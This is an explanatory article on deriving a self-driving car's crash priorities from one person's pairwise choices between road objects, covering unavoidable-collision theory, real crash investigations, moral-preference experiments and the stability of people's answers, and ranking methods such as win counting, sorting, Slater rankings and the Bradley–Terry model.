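# Learning a self-driving car's crash priorities from one person's ranking of road objects

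## The problem and the steps from a person's answers to a car's decision

A self-driving car's crash priorities are the order in which its software protects road objects when the car can no longer avoid hitting one of them. Road objects are all the things the car could hit, including people and animals. A government could write that order into law, a manufacturer could take it from a moral theory, and researchers have tried to derive it from the opinions of very large crowds. Another method uses one person's answers. In each question, the car must hit one of two objects, and she chooses which it should spare. A program turns her answers into a ranking, and a learning algorithm then adds objects she was not asked about.

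### Collisions that no manoeuvre avoids

A collision is unavoidable when the car will hit something whatever manoeuvre it makes. *Inevitable collision states*, the paper that introduced the formal version of this idea in robotics, defines such a state as one from which a collision eventually occurs whatever trajectory the robot follows. The definition accounts for how the robot and the obstacles move, so a gap between a car and a pedestrian can be long enough to avoid a collision at one speed but too short at another.

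A machine that could stop instantly could avoid a collision until it touched the obstacle. *The region of inevitable collision*, a section of a textbook on motion planning, shows that for a machine with momentum, the danger zone grows with the square of the speed. A car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 29 metres to stop from 45 miles per hour, and about 7 metres from half that speed. Thierry Fraichard, a roboticist at the French research institute Inria, concludes that a vehicle has limited time to decide and must reason far enough ahead about how its surroundings will change.

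A car can fail to avoid a collision without having had a choice between objects. On 23 January 2026, a child in Santa Monica, California, stepped into the road from behind a tall SUV, in front of a driverless car run by Waymo. Waymo's *a commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before it hit the child. The child was nine and the collision happened in a school zone, according to preliminary facts in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States. A ranking of objects matters when the car can still steer and would hit a different object in each direction, but not when one object blocks the way and the car can only brake.

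Either way, the response comes from software that somebody wrote before the journey. In March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's final report, the car's program treated a situation as an emergency if preventing a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or a very abrupt change in braking. It then withheld braking for one second while the system checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the human operator took over. If the maximum permitted braking could still prevent the collision after that second, the car applied it. If not, the car sounded an alert and slowed gradually, because the design ruled out hard braking that would only make a crash less severe.

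In Tempe the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car struck the woman at 39 miles per hour. Uber attributed the one-second delay to concern about false alarms. That is an engineering reason, but the rule still helped determine the car's speed when it hit her. The company later changed the program so that the car brakes as hard as permitted even when braking can only reduce the harm.

The car's position differs from the trolley problem, the philosophers' puzzle about whether to divert a runaway tram from five people towards one. The person at the switch has to choose on the spot. In *Ethical Considerations for a Decision Making System for Autonomous Vehicles*, Millan-Blanquel, Veres and Purshouse (2020) point out that the decision for a car comes long before the accident, so many parties have time to argue over it. They add that the car works with estimates, whereas the puzzle takes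 its outcomes as certain.

A car has crash priorities even if no one writes them into its program. A car that always brakes in its own lane protects whatever is in the next lane but may hit whatever is in front of it. Ordinary driving code already shifts risk between road users. Behavioral Scientist's *Your (Future) Car's Moral Compass* gives the example of a car between a truck on its left and a cyclist on its right. The room the car leaves on each side determines how much of the danger falls on the cyclist.

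### The five steps

Turning a person's opinions into a movement of the steering wheel takes five steps, each using the result of the one before.

1. Choose the objects. This step takes in the range of things a car may meet on the road and gives out a list short enough for one person to judge.
2. Ask for pairwise choices. The list goes in, and out comes a record of which object the person would spare from each pair if the car hit the other.
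3. Build a ranking. The record of choices becomes an order of the objects from most to least important to spare, with ties allowed.
4. Train a classifier. The ranked objects, each described by some measured properties, go in. The result is a function that gives a place to an object the person never judged.
5. Apply a decision rule. The rule takes the manoeuvres still open to the car, what each might hit and how probably, and the places of those objects in the ranking. It returns one manoeuvre.

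The person's part ends with her answers. In the emergency itself only the trained classifier and the decision rule have to run.

When she is asked to compare pairs, she doesn't have to put numbers on things. *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (2026) argues that people can often tell which of two traffic situations is more critical even when they couldn't give a well-calibrated probability of collision for either. Something similar seems likely for moral importance. Most people could choose between a dog and a traffic cone, though few could say how many cones a dog is worth.

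The pairs could also consist of whole manoeuvres. In *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026), human annotators see two simulated trajectories of a car and mark the more ethical one, and a model learns from those marks to score any trajectory. This design needs no ranking of objects. The annotators can consider speed and risk as well as what the car hits, but the person gets no list that she could read and correct. A ranking of objects is easy to read, but it contains nothing about speed or probability, so the decision rule has to add both.

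### Ana's fifteen answers

Suppose Ana is setting up her car. She judges six objects: a child, an adult pedestrian, a dog, a deer, an empty parked car and a traffic cone. These make fifteen pairs, and she answers for all of them.

| Object | Ana spares it over |
|---|---|
| Child | adult, dog, deer, parked car, cone |
| Adult pedestrian | dog, deer, parked car, cone |
| Parked car | deer, cone |
| Deer | dog, cone |
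| Dog | parked car, cone |
| Traffic cone | nothing |

A ranking of these objects has to meet two conditions. The first, completeness, means that for any two objects, either one ranks above the other or they are tied. Ana's answers are complete because she made a choice in every pair. They would still be complete if she had called the dog and the deer equally important, since that is a tie, but not if she had said the two couldn't be compared.

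Transitivity is the condition that if A comes before B and B before C, then A comes before C. Ana's choices meet this condition when she puts the child before the adult, the adult before the cone, and the child before the cone. They violate it in the middle of her list, where she spares the parked car over the deer and the deer over the dog, but the dog over the parked car. Three choices like these form a cycle. Ana may have a reason for each of them. Perhaps she thinks of the parked car's owner when she compares it with a wild deer, of the danger to her passengers when she compares a heavy deer with a small dog, and of the dog's pain when she compares it with the car.

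No ranking can agree with all fifteen answers. The order parked car, deer, dog matches two of the three choices in the cycle and contradicts the third, and every other strict order of those objects contradicts at least one. A program could instead place all three in one tier, a group of objects that share a place in the ranking. Ana's ranking would then have four tiers: the child, the adult, the parked car with the deer and the dog, and the cone. This reverses none of her choices, but it loses her preferences between the three objects that share a tier.

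A ranking also doesn't show the size of the gaps between objects. If it puts the child before the adult and the adult before the deer, we can't tell which gap is larger. Giving each object a number, called a score, adds this information. Millan Blanquel (2021), in *Ethical decision system for autonomous vehicles in unavoidable accident scenarios*, uses scores of 0.4 for pedestrians, 0.3 for vehicles, 0.2 for animals and 0.1 for objects, where a higher number makes a collision less acceptable. Her program adds a figure for the severity of the crash, drawn from accident statistics, which is 0.17 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.05 for hitting an animal. The totals are 0.57 and 0.25, so a pedestrian counts for a little over twice as much as an animal. That ratio is open to question, and a ranking alone doesn't imply it. Millan Blanquel doubts that such numbers are enough to justify a decision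 in a dilemma.

Ana will meet kinds of object on the road that aren't among the six she ranked, such as a horse. To place the horse, the system needs features, the measured properties that describe an object to a learning algorithm. For Ana's list, they might be whether the object is alive, whether it is human, how much it weighs and whether somebody owns it. A classifier is a learned function that takes those features and returns a tier or a place in the ranking. Trained on Ana's four tiers, it might put the horse (alive, not human, heavy, owned) with the deer and the dog. It might also be wrong about her, because it has only six examples to learn from and can't use a feature that nobody measured.

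This classifier depends on another one, in the car's perception system, which identifies the object and can get it wrong. According to the NTSB's timeline, the Uber car's system first labelled the woman in Tempe as a vehicle, then switched several times between "vehicle" and "other", and later settled on a bicycle. If Ana's car mistook an adult for an empty parked car, it would move that person down a tier, and questioning Ana more carefully would not prevent the error.

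The last step is to apply a decision rule, and different rules can lead to different decisions from the same ranking. Suppose an adult ranks above a deer, and swerving would certainly hit a deer, while holding the lane carries a one-in-ten chance of hitting an adult. Under a strict priority rule, the car protects the highest-ranked object first and considers lower ones only to break ties, so it swerves. Under an expected-harm rule, the car multiplies the probability of each harm by its badness and picks the manoeuvre with the smallest sum. If the badness is 0.4 for hitting the adult and 0.2 for hitting the deer, holding the lane comes to 0.04 and swerving to 0.2, so the car holds its lane.

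### One person, a population or a ready-made theory

Ana's ranking is meant to record what Ana thinks. Much of the data on crash dilemmas comes from the Moral Machine, a website that put them to millions of visitors, and researchers have often used it to find out what people think on the whole. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) took 18,254,285 pairwise comparisons by 1,303,778 voters, with each alternative described by 22 features, and averaged the voters' individual models into one profile. Such an average may suit a rule that binds everybody, but it is a poor guide to any one person. If Ana would spare the parked car over the deer and most voters would spare the deer, a car that follows the average would go against her ranking.

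Work toward either aim can help with the other. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018) treats a group's norms as a prior, a starting guess about any one member's values. A system that starts with such a guess could learn Ana's values from fewer answers.

Neither aim settles what a car ought to do. One of the Moral Machine's creators warns in Behavioral Scientist that people's reported preferences do not necessarily make wise or just policy, since the public can be ill-informed and biased. One person can be too, and a car that learns from that person alone has no other answers to offset the errors.

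A user could also skip the questions and pick a moral theory from a menu on the car's screen, as Millan-Blanquel, Veres and Purshouse of the University of Sheffield proposed in 2020. The car stores this setting. In an emergency, it first looks for a safe manoeuvre. If it finds none, it checks the remaining manoeuvres against the user's setting and stored legal requirements, and performs the one that satisfies the most constraints.

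Behind each theory stands an order of eight concerns:

- harm as few people as possible;
- keep the damage to any individual as small as possible;
- do not harm the passengers;
- do not harm people outside the vehicle;
- do not harm other vehicles with people in them;
- do not harm children or incapacitated people inside the vehicle;
- do not harm animals;
- do not hit objects, a class that includes walls, poles and empty cars.

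The theories are utilitarianism, which seeks the greatest overall good; the philosopher John Rawls's version of distributive justice, which tries to improve the worst outcome; two versions of deontology, the ethics of duties and rights; altruism; and ethical egoism.

| Theory | Order of the first six concerns |
|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | fewest people; least individual damage; passengers and people outside (tied); occupied vehicles; vulnerable passengers |
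| Distributive justice | least individual damage; fewest people; passengers and people outside (tied); occupied vehicles; vulnerable passengers |
| Deontology | people outside and vulnerable passengers (tied); fewest people; least individual damage; passengers; occupied vehicles |
| Kantian deontology | people outside; fewest people; passengers; least individual damage; occupied vehicles; vulnerable passengers |
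| Altruism | people outside; passengers; fewest people; least individual damage; occupied vehicles; vulnerable passengers |
| Ethical egoism | passengers; people outside; fewest people; least individual damage; occupied vehicles; vulnerable passengers |

Animals come seventh and objects eighth under every theory, so the order for Ana's six objects is always pedestrians, then animals, then objects. That order agrees with eleven of her fifteen answers and contradicts one, in which she spares the parked car over the deer. It doesn't rank the remaining three pairs (child and adult, dog and deer, parked car and cone) because each consists of two things of the same kind, and children are distinguished from adults only when they travel in the car.

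The menu has two advantages over Ana's answers. It covers her passengers and the number of people at risk, which are missing from comparisons of single road objects, and an order that experts have written out beforehand cannot contain a cycle. But the user also accepts the experts' interpretation of the theory. Someone who selects "altruism" may be surprised to find the passengers' safety ranked above keeping the number of victims low.

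## Asking a person to choose between two objects

When Ana chooses to spare the parked car and let her own car hit the deer, the program stores only that she chose the parked car over the deer. It stores her choice of the child over the traffic cone in the same form, so the record doesn't show if she made one choice instantly and the other after half a minute of doubt.

Her choice doesn't show her reasons either. If she spared the parked car because hitting it would hurt her passengers more than hitting a deer, she wasn't comparing the importance of the two objects. A designer can rule out that explanation by telling her to assume that nobody in her car will be hurt either way. Other misunderstandings may emerge only in conversation. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), an interview study of who should receive a donated kidney, gave each participant only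 three pairwise comparisons and included a discussion of them.

People take longer to answer when they are unsure. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked the same people the same questions about kidney patients on several days. On three questions that divided the participants, people took longer on average when they went against their usual choice (13.7 seconds compared with 9.1 on one question). A program can log Ana's response times without any extra work for her, though a long pause may only mean that she was interrupted.

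### Decisions about the design

The list of objects limits what a person can express. If it contains only "dog", Ana can't treat a guide dog differently from a stray. A longer list allows finer distinctions, but each added object creates a new pair with every object already on the list. *How does the method change what we measure?* (Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues, 2019) used a dog, a goat, a boar and people of different genders and ages. Some trials offered a choice between an obstacle and an empty lane. A participant who chose to hit the obstacle had probably misunderstood the task or stopped paying attention.

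The designer also decides whether Ana may decline to choose. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) required visitors to their website to pick one of two outcomes. If Ana cares equally about the dog and the deer, a forced choice makes her pick one arbitrarily, and the program records a preference she doesn't have. Boerstler and colleagues point out that an indifferent person may choose differently on different days while following the same strategy.

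A "no preference" button would avoid this, but pressing it would be ambiguous. Ana might press it because the two animals matter equally to her, because she can't compare them, or because she would rather not think about it. Separate buttons for "equally important" and "I can't compare these" would distinguish ties from failures of completeness, though she could still use either to avoid a hard question.

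The wording of the question also matters. The Moral Machine's question is "What should the self-driving car do?", and the kidney researchers also asked who *should* get the organ, not whom the participant would give it to. "Should" suits Ana's task because she is setting a rule in advance and won't be steering. But she may answer differently about "a car" and "your car". Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019), in *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, cite earlier research in which people favoured cars that minimise deaths but wanted their own car to protect them and their families.

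The viewpoint a person imagines can push answers in the same direction. In an online experiment by Frank and colleagues, a car had to kill either its only passenger or a pedestrian, and the analysis covered 609 people. Most people in each group spared the pedestrian. The share who sacrificed the pedestrian was 22.8 per cent among those who imagined being the pedestrian, 32.4 per cent among those who imagined being the passenger, and 30.7 per cent among observers.

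Where the passenger sat in the drawing also affected people's choices. In a further experiment with 302 people, the odds of sacrificing the pedestrian were 2.2 times as high with the passenger in the back as with the passenger in the front left seat, even though the car drove itself and the picture showed no steering wheel. Both objects in each of Ana's pairs are outside the car, so she can judge them as an observer, and the picture doesn't need a passenger.

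Where each object stands on the road can affect the choice. If the deer always stood in the car's own lane, a reluctance to swerve would look like indifference to deer. Awad and colleagues therefore switched the two outcomes between left and right at random, and varied which group the car would hit if it stayed on course. Visitors chose staying on course more often, by 6 percentage points. Sütfeld and colleagues found almost no preference for either lane, and a clear tendency towards inaction in only one of their two experiments. When Frank and colleagues changed the car's default path so that it led to the passenger's death, the answers did not shift significantly.

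These biases are small on average, and over thousands of answers random placement cancels them out. Ana gives only one answer per pair, so a habit of staying in lane could still decide her answer when she ranks two objects almost equally. The program could leave lanes out of the question, or ask about those pairs again with the lanes swapped.

Repeating questions also measures how consistent Ana is, provided she doesn't remember her last answer. The kidney researchers hid their repeats among dozens of other questions, swapped which side each patient appeared on and shuffled the order of the patients' features. A choice between a dog and a deer is harder to disguise than one between two patients with five features each, so Ana's repeats would probably need to come days apart.

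### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine, which went online in June 2016, is the best-known instrument of this kind. Awad and colleagues used it to collect 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. In each dilemma a self-driving car's brakes fail, and the visitor chooses between two pictures. In one the car stays on course and kills one group, and in the other it swerves and kills a different group. The program draws the one to five members of each group from twenty characters, including a pregnant woman, a male executive, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat.

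A session has thirteen dilemmas, and the program varies nine factors. Six concern the characters: species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status. Each of these six gets two dilemmas per session, and the remaining dilemma is entirely random. The other three factors are which group dies if the car does nothing, whether a group is riding in the car or crossing the road, and whether pedestrians are crossing legally. There are about 26 million possible dilemmas, not counting the entirely random ones.

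The design suits the study's purpose, which was to measure how much each factor matters to people in general. In the results, for example, the probability of sparing young characters was 49 percentage points higher than that of sparing old ones, averaged over everything else in the scene. The same data are poorly suited to learning one person's ranking.

If a visitor saves a girl crossing on green and sacrifices an elderly woman crossing on red, we can't tell whether the visitor chose by age or by the traffic light. Such coincidences average out over millions of visitors, but a single visitor sees only two dilemmas about age in a session.

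Comparing groups also makes it harder to infer how a person ranks individuals. One published example sets two elderly men and an elderly woman against a man, a woman and a boy. A choice between those groups doesn't imply any order between the boy and the elderly woman, since the visitor may have been thinking of the other four. Many of Ana's pairs never come up, because the characters include no deer, parked cars or cones. In the design behind the main results, a dog could face a cat only in the random dilemma.

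The data also can't show whether a visitor answers consistently, because she is extremely unlikely to see the same dilemma twice. The analysis assumes that a dilemma's position in the session doesn't affect her answer. The website also presents every death and every character's identity as certain. Awad and colleagues call this certainty technologically unrealistic, but they needed it to keep the project manageable.

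At the end of a session, the website shows each visitor a personal summary based on her thirteen answers, including the character she spared most and the weight she gave to each factor.

### Virtual reality and text

Ana could answer from a line of text on her phone, or in a headset while a virtual car carries her towards the two objects. Sütfeld and colleagues tested whether the medium changes the answers. Of their 85 participants, 43 wore a headset and 42 used a desktop screen. Everyone made 20 choices in a rendered street scene and 20 in a version with text and simple markers on a grey background. Headset users had 4.0 seconds to respond to the scene and 4.4 seconds for the text, while desktop users had no time limit.

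In the other experiment, 93 people wore headsets. The researchers compared the same time windows with much shorter ones, 1.2 seconds for the scene and 1.6 seconds for the text. They had removed the animals, so these participants chose only between people.

The results are in log-odds, where zero means no effect and each extra point multiplies the odds of sparing someone by about 2.7. Those odds are the probability of sparing the person divided by the probability of hitting them. The brackets show 95 per cent credible intervals, each of which has a 95 per cent probability of containing the true value if the statistical model is right.

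| Effect on the choice to spare a person | 85 participants | 93 participants |
|---|---|---|
| The person is young | 9.5 | 8.1 |
| The person is elderly | −7.4 | −6.9 |
| The person is female | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Street scene instead of text: change for the elderly | 1.8 (−0.3 to 4.0) | 4.6 (3.0 to 6.3) |
| Headset instead of desktop: change for the young | 1.0 (−2.3 to 4.4) | no comparison |
| Headset instead of desktop: change for the elderly | 2.0 (−0.9 to 5.0) | no comparison |
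| Headset instead of desktop: change for women | −0.7 (−2.1 to 0.7) | no comparison |
| Very short time window: change for the young | no comparison | −3.0 (−4.8 to −1.4) |
| Very short time window: change for the elderly | no comparison | 2.5 (0.8 to 4.3) |
| Very short time window: change for women | no comparison | −1.0 (−2.0 to 0.1) |

Sütfeld and colleagues conclude that the methods measure very similar things. That seems right for a ranking. Across the conditions, participants spared children in about 90 per cent of cases and elderly people in about 10 per cent, and the differences between conditions were small compared with that gap. The evidence is weaker for scores, because the interval for the headset's effect on the preference for young people reaches 4.4, nearly half the size of the preference itself. The headset group also had a time limit and the desktop group had none, so the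 experiment can't separate the effect of the headset from that of the time limit.

The clearest effect of the presentation is that participants valued elderly people more highly in the street scene than in the text. The word "elderly" may make age stand out more than a figure on the road does. Participants may also have mistaken the elderly virtual figures for younger adults, and some said they needed longer to tell them apart. People can respond differently to a label and a picture of the same object, so Ana's program should use only labels or only pictures.

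Very short time limits weakened the preferences based on age, as one would expect if people made more mistakes. Limits of about four seconds produced no clear change. But Frank and colleagues found an effect at five seconds, with 21.5 per cent of hurried participants sacrificing the pedestrian, against 36.5 per cent of those who had thirty seconds. They had excluded a quarter of the sample for answering too slowly in the hurried group or too quickly in the other, which may explain part of the difference. Their dilemma also weighed a passenger against a pedestrian, which may take more thought than choosing between two obstacles. Ana is answering before any journey, so there is no reason to rush her.

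The medium can matter far more outside traffic. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025) reviews experiments on the footbridge dilemma, in which the only way to save five people is to push one man to his death. In one experiment with 40 participants, 70 per cent sacrificed the man in virtual reality, but only 20 per cent endorsed doing so in a survey. The survey measured judgement while the virtual reality task measured action, so the difference can't be attributed to the medium alone. Sütfeld and colleagues suggest that traffic dilemmas might differ because they mostly involve weighing the possible victims, whereas in the classic dilemmas a rule against killing conflicts with the number of lives saved. Their participants were mostly young students, and none of their obstacles was inanimate, like the parked car or the cone.

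### Whether a person gives the same answer twice

To test consistency directly, Boerstler and colleagues invited people to as many as ten sessions over two weeks. Each session contained 60 pairs of fictional kidney patients, and six of those pairs appeared in every session. Stability is the share of times a person made her more frequent choice for a repeated pair. Someone who picks patient A eight times out of ten is 80 per cent stable, and the minimum is 50 per cent.

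In the larger of their two studies, 52 people gave enough answers for analysis. On three pairs where almost everybody agreed, average stability was above 98 per cent. On three pairs that divided the participants, it was between 85 and 88 per cent. Only five of the 52 people answered consistently on all six pairs.

Participants were less consistent when they valued the two patients about equally. The researchers measured this by estimating from each person's answers how much weight she gave to each feature, then adding up the weights for each patient. The number of differences between the patients didn't explain much of the inconsistency. Haste doesn't seem to explain it, since the deviating answers took longer. Accidental choices don't seem to either, since a window asked participants to confirm each choice, and they went back in fewer than 2 per cent of trials on any repeated pair.

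In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated question between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, depending on the question. They changed their answers least often when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. About two thirds of the more than 1,200 people who passed the attention checks did not complete three sessions. If the people who stayed were more careful than those who left, the true rate of changed answers is higher.

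These choices involve kidney patients, and Boerstler and colleagues warn that choices about autonomous vehicles might give very different results. They cite earlier research on dilemmas like the trolley problem in which 8 to 20 per cent of participants reversed their judgement, so the pattern also appears outside medicine. If it holds for driving, Ana would nearly always repeat her choice of the child over the cone, but would be less consistent when choosing between the dog and the deer.

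### What unstable answers do to a model

Suppose nine of Ana's fifteen pairs are easy, and she gives her usual answer to each of them 99 per cent of the time. The other six are close, and she gives her usual answer to each of those 86 per cent of the time, about the rate the kidney researchers found. If her answers vary independently, the chance that all fifteen match her usual choices is 37 per cent. A program that asks about each pair once will therefore probably record at least one answer that differs from her usual one.

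Such an answer can create a cycle where none exists. Suppose Ana's usual choices put the parked car, the deer and the dog in a consistent order, but all three pairs are close. At 86 per cent stability, about one round of questions in eight would still produce a cycle. So Ana may have had a good reason for each answer in her cycle, or she may just have been inconsistent that day, and we can't tell which from asking her each of the fifteen questions once.

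The close pairs are also the most useful to a learning algorithm. Knowing that Ana prefers a child to a cone reveals little that is particular to her. Her hard choices determine where the line falls between what she would spare and what she would hit, but Boerstler and colleagues note that her answers are least stable on those choices. Even a perfect model of her usual choices would mispredict 14 per cent of her answers on those six pairs.

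The effect shows up in trained models. Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model on each session and compared its predictions with those of models from the same person's other sessions. In the larger study, one type of model agreed on 79.6 per cent of all possible pairs of patients. Some of the disagreement comes from training on so few examples, because even models of simulated participants who always followed a fixed rule agreed on only 88.6 per cent. The remaining 9 points seem to come from people deciding differently from one session to the next. Models of different people agreed on 73.4 per cent, only about 6 points less than models of the same person.

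Keswani and colleagues found that one kind of individually trained model had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and fitted models both changed a lot than for people whose answers and models both stayed steady. A language model trained on everybody's pooled answers narrowed the gap to 5 points, but it made more errors than the individual models for every group. For the people who changed a lot, the individual models' predictions also tended to get worse as people answered more questions after the models were trained.

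If Ana's answers change at random, asking her about a close pair on three separate days and keeping the majority choice would raise the chance of recording her usual answer from 86 to about 95 per cent. If her choice keeps changing, the pair could be recorded as a tie.

If Ana has changed her mind, though, the program should keep her latest answer rather than the majority one. Some participants in Keswani and colleagues' study came to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been working out what mattered to them or getting tired, and the researchers found that they could not tell which from the choices alone. The program can show Ana her conflicting answers side by side and ask which one she stands by.

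## Turning choices into a ranking

Suppose the program shows Ana her conflicting answers and she stands by all fifteen. Her answers still form a cycle, in which she spares the parked car over the deer, the deer over the dog, and the dog over the parked car. A program can rank the objects anyway by counting wins, sorting, reversing as few answers as possible, or fitting a statistical model. For Ana, all of these methods put the child first, the adult second and the cone last, but they treat the cycle differently.

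### Counting wins

The simplest method is to count how many times Ana spared each object. She spared the child 5 times, the adult 4 times, and the parked car, the deer and the dog 2 times each. She never spared the cone. Ordering the objects by these totals gives four tiers, with the three objects in the cycle tied.

If a person chooses in every pair and two objects tie, her answers must contain a cycle. Ana spared the deer over the dog, so the dog could only match the deer's total by beating something that beat the deer, in this case the parked car. The totals also show how many three-object cycles there are. Six objects make 20 groups of three, and in a group without a cycle exactly one object beats both of the others. The child does this in 10 groups, the adult in 6, and the parked car, the deer and the dog in 1 each. That accounts for 19 groups, so the remaining one is a cycle.

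*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ranking methods, describes win counting as robust and needing little computation. Suppose Ana accidentally spares the cone over the child. The cone then has 1 win and still comes last. But the child drops to 4 wins and ties with the adult, even though Ana chose the child when she compared the two directly.

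The totals make poor scores because they depend on which objects are on the list. If Ana's list also contained a litter bin and a cardboard box, and she spared the adult over both but the cone over neither, the adult's lead over the cone would grow from 4 wins to 6, even though her view of adults and cones had not changed.

### Asking fewer questions by sorting

Six objects make 15 pairs, but 18 objects make 153. Sorting methods from computer science need fewer questions because they infer some answers from earlier ones. If Ana spares the adult over the deer and the deer over the dog, the program assumes she would spare the adult over the dog.

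Binary insertion adds one object at a time to a ranking. The program compares the new object with the middle of the ranking, then with the middle of the half it belongs in, and keeps halving until one place is left. OEIS's *Sorting numbers*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of integer sequences, lists the maximum as 11 questions for 6 objects and 59 for 18. Merge sort, which sorts two halves of the list and then combines them, has the same maximum.

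Merge insertion needs slightly fewer questions. *On the Average Case of MergeInsertion* (Stober and Weiß, 2019) describes the method, which compares the objects in pairs, sorts the winners the same way, and then inserts the losers. Six objects take 9.6 questions on average and never more than 10. No method can guarantee fewer than 10, because six objects have 720 possible strict orders, and nine answers that each pick one of two objects can distinguish at most 512.

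By the same reasoning, ranking 18 objects takes at least 53 questions in the worst case. *Lower Bounds for Sorting 16, 17, and 18 Elements* (Stober and Weiß, 2022) proved with an exhaustive computer search that the exact minimum is 54. At ten seconds a question, Ana would spend 9 minutes on 54 questions and over 25 minutes on all 153 pairs.

On her six objects, merge insertion could run like this:

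1. The program pairs the child with the adult, the dog with the deer, and the parked car with the cone. Ana spares the child, the deer and the parked car.
2. It sorts those three winners. She spares the child over the deer, the parked car over the deer, and the child over the parked car.
3. It inserts the adult, which it already knows to be below the child. She spares the adult over the deer and then over the parked car, so the adult comes second.
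4. It inserts the cone, which it already knows to be below the parked car. She spares the dog over the cone, so the cone comes last.

After nine questions, the ranking is child, adult, parked car, deer, dog, cone. The program never asked Ana to choose between the dog and the parked car. She would have spared the dog, but the program inferred that she would spare the car because she had put the car above the deer and the deer above the dog.

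The opening pairs determine which question is left out. In each row of this table, the child is also paired with the adult in the first round, and the child, the adult and the cone keep the same places as before.

| Other pairs in the first round | Order of the three middle objects | Question in the cycle that Ana never sees |
|---|---|---|
| Dog and deer; parked car and cone | parked car, deer, dog | dog or parked car |
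| Dog and parked car; deer and cone | deer, dog, parked car | parked car or deer |
| Parked car and deer; dog and cone | dog, parked car, deer | deer or dog |

So the parked car can finish third, fourth or fifth, depending on which questions came first. A sorting method that skips every question whose answer it can infer will never record a cycle, because the earlier answers already imply an answer to the cycle's last question. Ana's ranking will therefore look consistent even if her preferences contain a cycle. OpenDSA's *Optimal Sorting*, a textbook chapter that uses sports tournaments as its example, calls it unrealistic to assume that results are always repeatable and transitive.

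Slips also do more damage in a sort than in win counting. *Just Sort It!* (Maystre and Grossglauser, 2015) studies Quicksort, which picks one object at random, compares all the others with it, then sorts the objects above and below it separately. If Quicksort picks the child first and Ana accidentally spares the cone over the child, the cone goes to the top of the ranking. It rises five places and pushes each of the other five objects down one, a total displacement of ten places. Maystre and Grossglauser proved that the total displacement from one such slip is at most twice the distance in rank between the two objects, so this example reaches the maximum. With win counting, the same slip left the cone in last place.

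Their remedy is to sort the list several times. In tests on three datasets, repeated sorting did as well as ways of choosing the questions that need much more computation. One way to combine the results is Copeland's method, which scores each object by how many others it beats in a majority of the rankings. If Ana gives the same answers every time, Quicksort produces each of the three middle orders in a third of its runs, on average. The parked car is above the deer in two of those orders, the deer is above the dog in two, and the dog is above the parked car in two. With enough runs, the majorities reproduce her cycle and Copeland's method returns the three-way tie.

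Counting each object's wins would work less well with the answers from one sort. In the nine answers above, the adult and the parked car have two wins each, though Ana spared the adult over the car. The adult faced stronger opponents, which a count of wins doesn't reflect. Counting works best when every object meets the same opponents, as happens when Ana answers for all the pairs.

### Reversing the fewest answers

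A program can also look for the order that contradicts the fewest answers, known as a Slater ranking. Of the 720 strict orders of Ana's objects, three contradict only one answer, and all the others contradict at least two. They are the same three orders that sorting produced:

- parked car, deer, dog, which reverses her choice of the dog over the parked car;
- deer, dog, parked car, which reverses her choice of the parked car over the deer;
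- dog, parked car, deer, which reverses her choice of the deer over the dog.

A program that returns the first solution it finds would not show that two others fit equally well, so it should check for alternatives. *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* (2026) notes that finding a second order with no more contradictions than the best one proves that the best order is not unique.

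*k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting* (2017) describes finding a Slater ranking as NP-hard, meaning nobody knows a method that stays fast on every long list. That matters little for Ana. A computer can check 720 orders almost instantly. Eighteen objects have more than six quadrillion orders, but a program can avoid listing them by finding the best order for each of the 262,144 possible subsets, starting with the smallest.

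This method handles an isolated mistake well. If Ana accidentally spares the cone instead of the child, reversing that one answer removes every cycle it created, so the child still ranks above the adult, whereas win counting tied them.

Repeated questions can also decide between the three orders. Suppose Ana answers each of the three close pairs five times. She chooses the parked car over the deer five times, the deer over the dog four times, and the dog over the parked car three times. The order parked car, deer, dog contradicts four of her fifteen answers. The order dog, parked car, deer contradicts six, and deer, dog, parked car contradicts eight. If her answers are treated as votes, Kemeny's rule, a voting method that takes account of the size of each majority, picks the first order because it contradicts the fewest answers.

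Ana could settle this by withdrawing the answer she is least sure of. If she stands by all three, and she may be right to, counting reversals gives no reason to overrule one answer rather than another.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model gives each object a score and uses the scores to predict how often a person will choose one object over another. Fang and colleagues trace it to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo and a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Developers of language models now use the same formula to learn from people's choices between two responses. If object A has score *a* and object B has score *b*, then

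probability of sparing A over B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* − *b*)))

where exp means the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power in brackets. Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent. A lead of 1 gives 73 per cent, a lead of 2 gives 88 per cent, and a lead of 3 gives 95 per cent. If Ana gives her usual answer to a close pair 86 per cent of the time, the two objects are about 1.8 points apart. For an easy pair that she answers the same way 99 per cent of the time, the gap is about 4.6. Only the gaps matter, so adding 10 to every score would change no prediction.

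To fit the model, the program starts with any set of scores and calculates the probability of each of Ana's answers. The product of those probabilities is the likelihood. The program then adjusts the scores, one object at a time, until no adjustment raises the likelihood. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (Newman, 2022) gives an update rule that reaches the same result as Zermelo's original rule but took about a hundredth as many rounds in one set of simulations.

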